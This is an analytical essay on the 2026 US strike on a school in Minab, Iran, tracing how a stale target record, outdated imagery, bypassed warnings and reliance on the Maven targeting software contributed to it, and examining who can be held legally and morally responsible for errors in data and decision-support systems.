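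President Trump first blamed Iran for the strike, then said he was not certain, then said he would accept the Pentagon's findings (WRTV, *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*). Central Command, which carried out the strike, would not support his claim about Iran (The Intercept, *U.S. Military Refuses to Endorse Trump Claim That Iran Bombed Girls' School*, 2026). Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a US cruise missile that Iran does not possess (Zee News, *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*). In July, Trump conceded that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces was possible, but suggested without evidence that images of the fragments could be "AI generated" (Cohen, CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

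Admiral Cooper told Congress in May that the investigation was complex because the school sat on an active cruise missile site (The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief*). The UN mission found no sign of military use at the school. Both could be right, because the school stood beside a military base. Amnesty International (2026) found that the attack directly struck the school and 12 other structures in the neighbouring compound. Missiles in that compound could make its buildings lawful targets, but would not make the school a lawful target.

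Death tolls differ too. Airwars (2026) includes the pharmacy next to the school in its count. Amnesty International notes in *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) that an internet blackout in Iran made independent checks harder.

| Who gives the figure | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Iranian authorities, in Amnesty International | 168, including at least 110 pupils |
| Iranian state media, in Cohen | 168 children and 14 adults |
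| UN mission, in Berliner Zeitung | More than 150, including about 120 children |
| Bloomberg, in The Straits Times | More than 150, including at least 123 children |
| Airwars | At least 157, with at least 95 wounded |
| US government | No public figure found |

Some of the difference comes from counting all 168 dead as children. The Iranian judiciary's news agency reported at least 110 pupils killed, but its breakdown of 66 boys and 54 girls adds to 120. That is close to the UN and Bloomberg figures, so about 120 children is the best-supported estimate. Senators who wrote to Hegseth in April used a higher total of 175 children and teachers (U.S. Senate, 2026).

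### How the school stayed on the target list

The site had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images showed changes going back nearly a decade. New walls and separate entrances divided the school from the compound, and a football pitch, play areas and lines for pupils to stand on appeared in its grounds. The school operated openly. US intelligence needed to update its records to reflect the change, but nobody had made a mistake at this stage.

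In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed the changes and left a note in a digital tool. That tool had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. This was an integration error, because the US government had the correct information but it never reached the people who chose targets. Public accounts do not identify an office responsible for transferring such notes to the database or report whether the analyst warned whoever maintained it.

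The database therefore still described the site as a Guard facility, a source-data error. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* traces the label to the Defense Intelligence Agency. The "target coding" that Central Command received from the agency marked the school building as a military target. Senator Tim Kaine also named the agency in a letter of 24 July on the U.S. Senate website, and asked about "preselected lists of targets". The building had apparently been through one round of checks before the war, so later reviewers had a reason to trust the label.

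Imagery specialists and target planners could still have caught the error by looking at a recent picture, which would have shown the pitch in the yard. According to Bloomberg's sources, the satellite images in use were out of date. Old images would have matched the old record, so comparing the two would have seemed to confirm that the building was military.

Trump's order for an overwhelming opening assault then shortened the time for review. In a few days, staff reassessed and approved more than 1,000 possible targets, work that had previously taken weeks or months. Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. A mission authority may have good military reasons for haste, but a short deadline reduces the chance that someone will question an old entry.

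About three dozen people took part in the Minab strike between the first step and the missile launch, including analysts, imagery specialists, planners, lawyers and commanders. Lawyers judged the target permissible, and specialists estimated the harm to civilians. The responsible commander had to decide whether the intelligence was sufficient and whether forces had taken adequate precautions, and answered yes to both. Investigators found that people along the whole chain were very confident in the false belief that the site was still military. Berliner Zeitung cautions that some of them may not have independently checked the building's classification.

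The staff who specialise in protecting civilians did not take part. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. Cooper confirmed at a congressional hearing that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school. In ProPublica's account of the programme, a former adviser named Bryant, once a special operations targeting specialist, believed that the military had at last been getting serious about civilian harm.

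According to Berliner Zeitung, the investigators blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the unit out of planning. No rule required the unit's review, although it had become routine in recent years. Its members would have examined the civilian surroundings and looked for less dangerous ways to attack. Bloomberg does not settle whether such a review would have saved the school. At one hour per target, ten people would need more than 12 working days to review 1,000 targets, so even the old team could not have reviewed them all in a few days. The team could have started with targets close to civilian buildings, but someone would first have had to recognise that the Minab target was one of them.

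In July, CNN reported a further failure involving the most senior people in the chain. Three sources said the target-development platform contained alerts for staff to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Senior commanders received messages about the outdated database and "bypassed warnings" before the attack, according to the report as quoted by Common Dreams. Two of the sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets.

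Bloomberg's sources described a different lapse at Central Command, where some staff expected Maven to flag old or contradictory intelligence and apparently took the absence of a warning as reassurance. The West Point experiment did not test this form of automation bias.

The table assigns each failure to the role that appears to have been responsible for it. The Pentagon has not published its own assignments, so these are based on the reported facts and US doctrine.

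| Link | Role that owned it | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| School separated from the compound | Intelligence analysts, who had to record the change | None yet |
| 2019 note in an unconnected system | Agencies that ran the two systems | Integration error |
| Unchanged target record | Defense Intelligence Agency; Central Command for its own target list | Source-data error |
| Old satellite images | Imagery specialists and target planners | Source-data error, and a missed check |
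| Days instead of weeks for review | President and Central Command's commander | Decision about time |
| No civilian-harm review | Secretary of Defense for the cuts; probably Central Command for leaving the team out | Missing safeguard |
| Bypassed warnings, as CNN reported | Senior commanders | Decision to accept a known risk |
| Expectation that Maven would flag stale data | Central Command staff; possibly those who trained them | Automation bias |

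### Palantir's reply and the tools it added

No public evidence shows that Maven malfunctioned. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that nothing suggested its software was at fault. The statement implies that the government is responsible for the data. That would be a normal division of responsibility between a customer and a software company, but no published contract text appears to confirm it for Maven.

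Palantir's claim about data fits the known facts, because the false label came from a government agency. Its claim about deficiencies is harder to judge without knowing what the company had told its users. Bloomberg could not establish why staff expected Maven to catch stale records. One possible reason is Palantir's 2023 brochure for its general targeting product, which mentions warnings about the "decay time" of intelligence. An officer who had read it could reasonably have assumed that such a warning was switched on. There is no evidence that anyone at Central Command read it, and the fault could equally lie in training.

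AI models seem to have played a smaller part in the mistake than some headlines suggest. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But The New York Times wrote in March that Claude does not directly create targets, and that officials thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. The Washington Post (2026) reported that an intelligence error was the probable cause. Bloomberg's later sources gave reliance on AI a larger role than these early judgments did, though they were describing how people used Maven rather than a wrong output from a model.

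According to Berliner Zeitung, the record entered Maven with other possible targets, and the site was among those recommended for the first day. It is unclear whether the software or the staff made that recommendation. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* finds no evidence in the published accounts that software chose the school by itself. Even if Maven ranked the site highly, the ranking could have been correct for the naval facility described in the record.

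After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with them told Bloomberg that they look for factors that would "disqualify a target" and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The same person said the functions had already found some anomalies, but did not say how many there were or how many were real errors.

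The new functions show that Palantir could build such a check within months, but not that the earlier version was defective, since a product can work as specified and still lack a useful safeguard. It is also uncertain whether the new functions would have saved the school. They can compare only the data they can reach, and the 2019 note was in a system with no link to the target database. Recent satellite images would have helped if Maven had access to them and the tool could recognise a playground.

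The CNN and Bloomberg accounts also imply different remedies. Adding a warning could prevent a repeat if staff went ahead because Maven gave none. If commanders bypassed warnings, another alert would add little unless it also blocked approval until someone had checked the record. Both accounts may be true, because commanders could have received alerts about the age of the whole database while analysts waited for Maven to flag a specific contradiction. The unpublished report would presumably show which failure mattered more.

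### Who controlled the evidence afterwards

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to the Hindustan Times. Analysts finished the first two stages of battle damage assessment, the standard review of a strike's effects, within a week. Those stages also indicated US responsibility, Cohen reports. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency would normally examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence.

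Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. An official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage and needed people from outside Central Command and the agencies involved in the strike. That argument is reasonable, because the Defense Intelligence Agency would have been reviewing a mistake based partly on its own data. One of the sources answered that both inquiries could have run at the same time. The agency's review could have supplied evidence, though it would not have decided who was at fault.

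The agency also had reason to be cautious. About a year earlier, it had assessed US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites without an express request from Central Command. Its findings contradicted Trump's claim that the attack had "obliterated" Iran's capabilities, which angered the White House and Hegseth. The agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. Cohen's sources said senior leaders did not want a repeat.

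The delay mattered for military operations as well as public accountability. Investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike, but Central Command allowed only a handful of officers to see the interviews. US forces were still attacking targets in Iran, and the sources said the interviews could have helped commanders avoid further mistakes. Correcting the Minab entry would prevent a second attack on that school but would not reveal other old entries with the same fault. Cooper testified that the command had not investigated any other allegation of civilian harm. The senators' April letter mentions reports of attacks on more than 20 schools and a dozen health facilities, though it does not establish that US forces carried out all of them.

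A general from outside Central Command, whom the Pentagon has not named, led the inquiry. Lawmakers said the general submitted a first version of the report in April. Central Command kept it, and an official said the failures went back years and needed further examination. On 19 May, Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). AP (2026) noted in July that more than 120 days had passed without a final accounting. In October, The Straits Times reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was ongoing.

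The elections have passed, and there appears to be no public sign of the report or public record of discipline for anyone involved. The Iranian agency Mehr News reports that Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced articles of impeachment against Hegseth that cite Minab. An impeachment would concern Hegseth's conduct in office, including the removal of rules to protect civilians, and would not establish who failed to correct the record.

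Congress may force some disclosure through the unfinished fiscal 2027 defence bill. A House provision by Representative Sara Jacobs would require the Pentagon to send the Minab report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. This deadline is weak because the 30 days would not begin while the Pentagon described the investigation as ongoing. The provision also would not require publication. The Senate draft would seek to compel the release of the Minab report and other civilian-harm investigations, which could show whether the same faults recurred.

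Berliner Zeitung reports that the UN mission found the failure to update the data and verify the target went beyond negligence. The Iranian newspaper Kayhan quotes the mission as finding that the United States knew of a considerable risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. CNN's report of bypassed warnings would support that finding if the commanders understood that the warnings covered Minab, but would support it less if they saw only a general notice about an old database. The White House dismissed the mission's report, saying that the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights".

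### Barisha, where a Maven detection came first

An old record brought the school in Minab to the attention of Maven's users. In the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019, Maven itself reportedly drew attention to the victims. US special forces were raiding the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, and most of their surveillance was focused on it. According to Shabibi, an early version of Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack.

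The vehicle carried three farm workers on their way home from an olive press. Helicopters killed two of them, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The third, a father of five named Barakat, lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

If this account is right, the model correctly detected a vehicle. The mistake was a human judgment that the people inside were a threat, and the ground commander held the authority to approve the strike. A better object detector would have found the same car, but telling farm workers from fighters required other information or a more careful person.

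Maven may still have contributed by drawing a commander's attention to the car during a raid, when he had little time to find out who was in it. Without the detection, the three men might have driven past unnoticed. But the same detection could have saved American lives if the car had carried fighters, so the case does not show that the troops would have been better off without Maven.

The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. After an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results. There appears to be no public record of any sanction. Shabibi's account of Maven's role came seven years after the strike, which suggests that an inquiry can easily leave out the software's part.

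### Belgrade, Kunduz and Kabul

US forces made similar mistakes without this kind of AI. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a US bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had meant to nominate the nearby headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency as a target. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told the House intelligence committee that July that an officer had the headquarters' street address but not its exact location, and had estimated the location from the numbering on parallel streets. Tenet called this method severely flawed.

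Reviewers might have noticed that the building was an embassy, but none of the databases they used to validate targets had its correct location. Databases still placed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. Some US officials knew the new address, just as an analyst knew about the changes in Minab. One intelligence officer doubted the target before the strike and telephoned the US task force in Naples, but he had no power to interrupt the attack himself, and his call did not stop it.

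In 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer and disciplined six others over the misidentification and the failure to catch it. No sanction appears to have been publicly reported for leaving the embassy's old address in the databases.

On 3 October 2015, an AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The hospital was correctly listed in the no-strike database, but General John Campbell, the US commander in Afghanistan, said in November that the aircraft had taken off without the list or its usual briefing. The coordinates of the intended target, a government building that the Taliban had reportedly seized, led the crew to an open field. They then searched for a building that matched a verbal description and chose the hospital.

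A minute before firing, the crew sent its headquarters the location of the building it was about to attack. The headquarters had the no-strike list, but nobody there noticed that the location was on it. MSF telephoned at 2.20 am, about 12 minutes into the attack. By Campbell's account, the headquarters did not realise its mistake until 2.37, after the gunship had stopped firing. People with the authority to halt the strike therefore had the information they needed for 17 minutes but did not use it in time.

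Sixteen people, including a general, received administrative punishments ranging from counselling and reprimands to removal from command. None faced criminal charges. Central Command's investigation, published in April 2016, found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war but had not known they were attacking a hospital.

Before the Kabul strike of August 2021, a strike cell in Qatar wrongly identified the aid worker Zamarai Ahmadi as a threat and followed his car around the city, Janes reported. General Chris Donahue approved the attack, which killed Ahmadi, two other men and seven children. The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* (2021) quotes one source who said such incidents are "almost always an intelligence assessment problem". The Pentagon later decided not to punish anyone.

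| Strike | Part played by AI | What went wrong | Known sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, 1999 | None | Flawed method of locating the target; old embassy address in databases | CIA dismissed one officer and disciplined six others |
| Kunduz, 2015 | None | Crew mistook a hospital for its target and lacked the no-strike list | Administrative punishment for 16 people |
| Barisha, 2019 | Maven reportedly detected the vehicle | Commander treated farm workers as a threat | None found |
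| Kabul, 2021 | None reported | Strike cell mistook an aid worker for an attacker | None |
| Minab, 2026 | Staff used Maven to prepare targets | Old record, old images and missed checks | None found |

The Belgrade strike resembles the Minab strike closely enough to show that stale target data was a problem before AI. The CIA nominated only one target in the 1999 campaign and got it wrong, so officers could make this kind of error even when they had few targets to handle. In Minab, Maven reportedly let staff prepare far more targets in the time available and gave some of them a reason to think that software was doing the checking.

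Officials explained the older strikes sooner. Tenet testified less than three months after the Belgrade strike, and Campbell described the main failures in Kunduz within two months. Nearly nine months after Minab, the public still depends on anonymous officials for information about the strike. The publicly known penalties from these inquiries were for choosing the wrong building or failing to catch the mistake, and none were for failing to update a database.

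## Why responsibility for data and model errors is hard to assign

The law partly explains why nobody seems to have been punished for leaving an old record in a database. Most ways of holding an individual responsible depend on what that person knew, intended or had a duty to do, and an outdated record often involves several people who each knew only some of the facts.

Suppose the strike in the depot example kills patients at the clinic. The people who might be held responsible are a data clerk who never updated the entry, a developer at the company whose image model mislabelled the water tankers, and the commander who approved the strike.

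### State responsibility

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The conduct of soldiers and intelligence officials counts as the state's own, even when they exceed their orders. The Hague Convention of 1907, which binds the United States, also makes a state responsible for everything its armed forces do and liable to pay compensation for violations.

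Under these rules, nobody has to establish whether the clerk or the commander was careless, because both act for the state. The model's developer works for a private company, whose conduct is not normally attributed to the state, but the decision to use the model is the state's.

Proving a breach is harder. The duty of precautions requires only what is feasible, so hitting a clinic by mistake is not automatically a violation. A claimant would have to show that US forces could feasibly have done more, such as comparing the entry with a recent image. Lawyers also disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake can breach the ban on attacking civilians.

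The UN fact-finding mission on Iran found a breach in Minab. It concluded that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact", according to NHPR's *U.N.-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran* (2026). That finding rules out a stray missile and places the fault in the choice of target. In Lamerd, the other strike the mission examined, even who carried out the strike is disputed. US Central Command said in March that its forces had launched no strikes into the city that day.

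The UN mission cannot bring criminal cases (CNA, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026), though other courts might use its evidence. The International Court of Justice can hear a claim between two states only if both accept its jurisdiction, and the United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s. So although state responsibility fits data errors better than any other route, a victim's government may have nowhere to enforce it.

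### War crimes and honest mistakes

The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks at civilians or civilian objects, or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. A mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge. The mistake need not be reasonable, although judges may doubt that the accused sincerely held an absurd belief.

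The commander who believed the entry listing the clinic as a depot would have a defence, even if he was careless. The clerk and the developer did not intend to attack a clinic either. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court, so its prosecutor would also need another basis for jurisdiction, such as a declaration by Iran accepting it.

Some judges have applied a lower standard. In the Galić case, about the siege of Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2003 that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes recklessness, which means knowing of the risk and going ahead anyway, but not negligence. By that standard, a commander could be guilty if they approved the strike without a check after reading a warning that the depot's record was obsolete.

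The UN mission's finding of recklessness in Minab applies to a state, whose awareness can be pieced together from what different analysts and commanders knew. But to convict an individual, a prosecutor would have to show that one person understood the risk to this building.

### Command responsibility

Officials often say that the commander is responsible for a strike, meaning that he answers to his superiors for it. Command responsibility in criminal law is much narrower. A superior is guilty if he had effective control over subordinates who committed a crime, knew or had reason to know of the crime, and failed to prevent or punish it. The Rome Statute lowers the knowledge requirement for military commanders to "should have known".

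Command responsibility depends on a crime by a subordinate. If the analyst who nominated the clinic made an honest mistake, there is no crime for the commander to answer for. A regional commander also has no effective control over a clerk at an agency on another continent. Software is not a subordinate, because it cannot commit a crime or be punished. The commander would be responsible under this rule if, for example, he learned that his analysts were knowingly passing off civilian homes as military sites and let them continue.

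### Military discipline

Military discipline is the main way to hold people responsible for ordinary carelessness. Under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law for US service members, a court-martial can convict someone of dereliction of duty. The prosecutor must prove that the accused had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and failed to perform it, whether wilfully, through neglect or through culpable inefficiency. Commanders can also reprimand people or remove them from their posts without a trial.

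Whether the clerk was derelict depends on what he was required to do. If a regulation required him to review every fixed site once a year and he skipped the depot twice, he probably was. If his office only tried to keep its records current, a prosecutor would struggle to name the duty he broke. The analyst who logged the changes in Minab may have done everything the job required.

The military code generally does not cover the developer or the many intelligence staff who are civilians. The developer's company could discipline him, and an intelligence agency can reprimand or dismiss its staff, as the CIA did after the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The commander can be charged under the code if he ignored a required check, but he has a good defense if the lawyer, the analyst and the imagery specialist all told him that the target was valid.

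Court-martial charges must also generally be brought within five years, so an omission in 2019 may already be too old to prosecute unless a court treats it as a continuing failure.

### Claims against suppliers

The victims' families normally cannot sue the US government for negligence in an American court. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which permits many such suits, excludes claims arising from combatant activities in wartime and claims arising in foreign countries. Their main alternative is to sue the supplier.

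The leading case is now the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). Fluor ran services at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, where a Taliban operative employed by its subcontractor carried out a suicide bombing in 2016. He had checked out tools he did not need for his job and used them to build the bomb. Winston Hencely, a soldier permanently disabled by the blast, sued Fluor for negligent supervision. Army investigators had found Fluor primarily responsible, but lower courts blocked the suit because it arose from combatant activities under military command.

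On 22 April 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that result by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that working in a war zone does not by itself shield a contractor. A contractor has a defence when the suit challenges something the military ordered or authorised. Fluor had allegedly broken the military's instructions, so the suit could continue, though the justices did not decide whether Fluor was liable.

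For faulty equipment, the main defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), about a Marine pilot who drowned after a helicopter crash. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the government's contract required it to open outward. Under *Boyle*, a supplier escapes liability for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

- the government approved precise specifications
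- the equipment conformed to them
- the supplier warned the government of the dangers they involved

The defence generally fails for a stock product, or where the specifications did not address the alleged defect. The justices gave the example of a government order for an air conditioner that specifies the cooling capacity but not how to build the machine. The maker can meet both the order and the ordinary duty to build the machine safely.

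These rules could produce opposite results for two versions of Maven. If the program office had approved a screen that hid the age of database records, and Palantir had built exactly that and warned of the danger, the company would have a strong defence. If the government had asked only for a map that combined its data, and Palantir's standard software dropped the dates, it would resemble the air conditioner case. Claude falls somewhere in between, because the Pentagon tests and approves each finished version, but that is not the same as specifying the behaviour that later went wrong.

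*Hencely* concerned base security, so how judges would apply it to licensed software is uncertain. A family would also have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the death, rather than a wrong record or a careless approval. Palantir would presumably blame the data. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) cites two people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts, who said the government keeps primary responsibility for the quality of the information fed into Maven.

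Justice Samuel Alito's dissent warned that a contractor that blames the military in its defence may demand sensitive documents and cross-examine commanders, and that a jury may end up judging wartime decisions. In a suit over a target folder, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege, which might leave the family without evidence or the company without its defence. The majority's rule is fairer to people harmed by a contractor's own carelessness, but Alito was right that judges can't always separate the contractor's mistake from the military's.

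The government could bring its own claim against Palantir for breach of contract. The same two people said that staff who use tools such as Maven often understand the product differently from how the contract describes it. Central Command's staff may have expected Maven to flag stale records, but that expectation alone would not create a contractual duty, though it would matter more if Palantir had encouraged it. Palantir employs several former senior officers, some of whom work at Central Command's headquarters to keep the software running and might know what the company told users.

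Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicted that contractors would reconsider risk and pricing after *Hencely*. A software company might respond by testing more carefully, or by asking the government to specify and approve more features so that the company can use the *Boyle* defence.

The table applies each route to the clinic.

| Route | Test | Data clerk | Model developer | Approving commander |
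|---|---|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | The state's conduct breached an obligation | The clerk's conduct counts as the state's | Usually outside; the state's use of the model counts | His conduct counts as the state's |
| War crimes | Intent and knowledge; recklessness before some courts | Outside, unless he falsified the entry to cause an unlawful attack | Outside, short of similar intent | Inside if he knew, or perhaps if he consciously ignored the risk |
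| Command responsibility | A subordinate's crime, effective control, knowledge and failure to act | Outside; he commands nobody | Outside | Inside only if a subordinate committed a crime |
| Discipline | Neglect of a duty that the person knew or should have known | Inside if the duty was his; civilians face employment sanctions | Outside | Inside if he skipped a required check |
| Claim against a supplier | A defect or carelessness that the military did not order | Outside | The company is inside if the defect was its own | Outside |

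### Many hands, responsibility gaps and crumple zones

Philosophers have asked whether these gaps in responsibility are a flaw in the law or whether sometimes nobody deserves the blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) that because many officials contribute to a government decision, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. He called this the problem of many hands.

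Thompson argued for judging individuals by whether they contributed to the outcome and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance excuses an official only if he was not negligent in failing to find out. Thompson rejected placing all the responsibility on the person at the top, who may have had no way to know, or on the organisation as a whole, which would excuse each member.

His account fits cases of outdated records well. The clerk, the imagery specialist and the commander each contributed to the clinic's destruction, and each can plead ignorance. Whether that plea succeeds depends on how easily each could have learned the truth. The hardest case is a fault in the organisation, such as two databases that nobody was told to connect, because everyone may have done their job properly.

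People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can predict and control what it does. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that neither can fully predict a machine that changes its own behaviour through experience, so it would be unjust to blame them for everything it does. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

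Matthias's argument applies to less of military decision support than it may seem to. A database entry does not learn, so an error in source data does not create the responsibility gap he describes. Claude as installed on the Pentagon's systems stays the same until someone replaces it, so a program office can test the exact version that officers will use. Testers can estimate how often a model mislabels tankers, even though they cannot predict which ones it will mislabel. The person who then accepts that error rate can be held responsible for the decision.

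Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. He argues it would be unfair to blame the programmers, who could not predict the choice, or the commander, whose orders did not determine it. He also argues that punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow believes a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

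With Maven, a person chooses the target, so Sparrow's argument does not apply directly. Blanchard and Bruun draw a similar distinction in law. They write that the concern with autonomous weapons is whether users can foresee and control the effects, while the concern with decision support is that users rely too heavily on the software in their legal assessments and become passive approvers. A passive approver may still be to blame for being passive, so the gap in responsibility is smaller than in Sparrow's case.

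In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish worries that blame can land on the wrong person. She compares human operators to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver, because they take blame that would otherwise fall on the technology and its makers. Her cases include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. The operators received much of the blame for thinking a valve was closed, even though the indicator light they relied on showed only that the control system had told it to close.

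An officer who approved the clinic as a target from a screen that showed no date could be in the same position. Khyati Singh, a research analyst in New Delhi, makes the legal version of this argument in *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). She calls the result "accountability by default", in which the final operator bears all the responsibility for a recommendation he had neither the time nor the information to contest.

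Elish's warning is sound for discipline and public blame, but Singh overstates the law. An operator who honestly believed what the screen showed has a good defence to a war crime charge, and the duty of precautions also covers people who plan attacks. From what is publicly known about Minab, nobody at any level appears to have taken the blame so far, which suggests a different danger from the one Elish describes.

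### Three replies

Armed forces commonly answer that the commander accepts the risk when he chooses to use the tool. Sparrow considered this reply, which treats the tool like artillery. An officer who fires artillery knows that some shells may miss, and he is responsible for firing them anyway. The comparison works for a model with a known error rate, but a commander cannot accept a risk he has no means of knowing about. For this reason, Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, recommend giving Danish commanders enough information about testing, training and system risk to meet the legal standard expected of them.

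Singh proposes tests that could show whether the acceptance was real. They ask whether the operator could explain why the system recommended the target and which things the system cannot distinguish, and whether he had time for a meaningful legal assessment. She would also let an operator reject any recommendation on a "gut feeling". A gut feeling is a reasonable ground for refusing to strike, but it could never justify an attack.

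Thompson's approach supports another reply, that each person's blame does not shrink because others share it. If both the clerk and the imagery specialist could easily have prevented the strike, each is responsible for failing to do so. It still seems harsh to hold a clerk who missed one update responsible for dozens of deaths in the same way as a commander who ignored a warning. Judging each person by what they could have foreseen would allow for that difference.

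In *War Torts* (2016), the law professor Rebecca Crootof argues that states should have to pay for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons, even when no one intended them. Her approach does not depend on individual guilt and could also apply to decision support. It would help victims most, but paying them would not help identify which database to repair or which officer to retrain.

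### The proof that each error needs

Blame for the clinic depends on records that show what was wrong and who could have known. Investigators need different records for different errors.

| Possible fault | What an investigator must show | Records needed | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-data error | What the entry stated that day, who knew better and who had to change it | History of the record, with dates and authors; notes in other systems | Intelligence agencies |
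| Model error | The model gave a wrong output from sound data | Model version, inputs, settings and output; test results | Program office or the agency that ran the model; supplier for training records |
| Integration error | Correct information existed but did not arrive | Transfer logs; copies of both databases from that day | Program office; agencies at each end |
| Careless review | What the reviewer could see, and what he did | Screen contents, warnings, files opened, times; interviews | Headquarters |

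Investigators have to secure these records early. If an agency corrects the depot entry after the strike without keeping the old text, nobody can prove what the commander saw. If the program office replaces a model and deletes the earlier version, investigators cannot rerun that version on the same image. Even if they have the earlier version, rerunning it may not reproduce the original output, because a language model can give different answers to the same request. A saved copy of the original output would be better evidence than an attempt to reproduce it.

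Fault can depend on whether the screen showed a warning. A reviewer who went ahead despite one may be at fault, but if none appeared, the fault may lie with whoever designed or configured the display. Accounts of Minab differ on what the screen showed, and outsiders cannot see the interviews that might settle it.

Public accounts differ about why US forces chose the school. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission's report says US forces failed to adequately verify intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times described an uncorrected entry for a Revolutionary Guard facility. These would be different errors by different people. A report about the commander's movements might come from an informant and be hours old, whereas the entry had been wrong for years.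 Both accounts could be true if the site was already on the target list and news of the commander raised its priority. The history of the target folder would probably settle the question, but the Pentagon has not released it.

### An invented example: 20 stale records in 1,000 targets

Suppose a headquarters has 1,000 targets on its list, and 20 of them rest on stale records of buildings that civilians now use. Three reviewers check the list in turn. Each catches 80 per cent of stale records, and each works independently, so the chance of his missing one does not depend on whether the others missed it. On average, the number that gets through is:

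20 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16

At that rate, about one such list in seven would contain even a single stale target. Now suppose that only the first reviewer really checks, and the other two see his approval and trust it. The number becomes:

20 × 0.2 = 4

When two of the three reviewers sign without checking, every file still carries three signatures, but the expected number of wrong targets is 25 times as high, at 4 instead of 0.16. Responsibility for the additional 3.84 is hard to divide between the two reviewers who did not check.

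If the second reviewer had done his job and the third had not, 0.8 stale targets would have got through instead of 4, so the second reviewer's lapse seems to account for 3.2 of them. The same calculation gives 3.2 for the third reviewer. The total of 6.4 is more than the 3.84 that the two lapses added together, because each reviewer would have caught many of the same errors. The second reviewer could also argue that his lapse would have added only 0.64 if the third had done his job. An investigator could average 3.2 and 0.64 and assign 1.92 to each reviewer, but nothing in the facts makes that the correct share.

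Thompson's approach avoids the division. Each reviewer failed to do his check, and neither is excused by the other's failure. Similarly, a charge of dereliction doesn't require proof that the lapse caused a death. A claim or charge that does depend on causation is harder to prove. For any one of the four targets, there is an 80 per cent chance that the second reviewer would have caught the error. That might satisfy a civil court, where the standard is normally "more likely than not", but it would usually leave reasonable doubt in a criminal trial.

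The reviewers may also have a good defence. If they were told only to confirm that someone had checked the record, they followed their instructions, and the fault lies with whoever wrote the procedure. If they had 20 seconds for each target, the fault lies at least partly with whoever set the pace. The first reviewer missed four records but performed as well as anyone expected. The commander thought he was accepting the risk that remains after three checks, but there had been only one. He is much less to blame if nobody told him, and much more to blame if his own deadline made the other two impossible.

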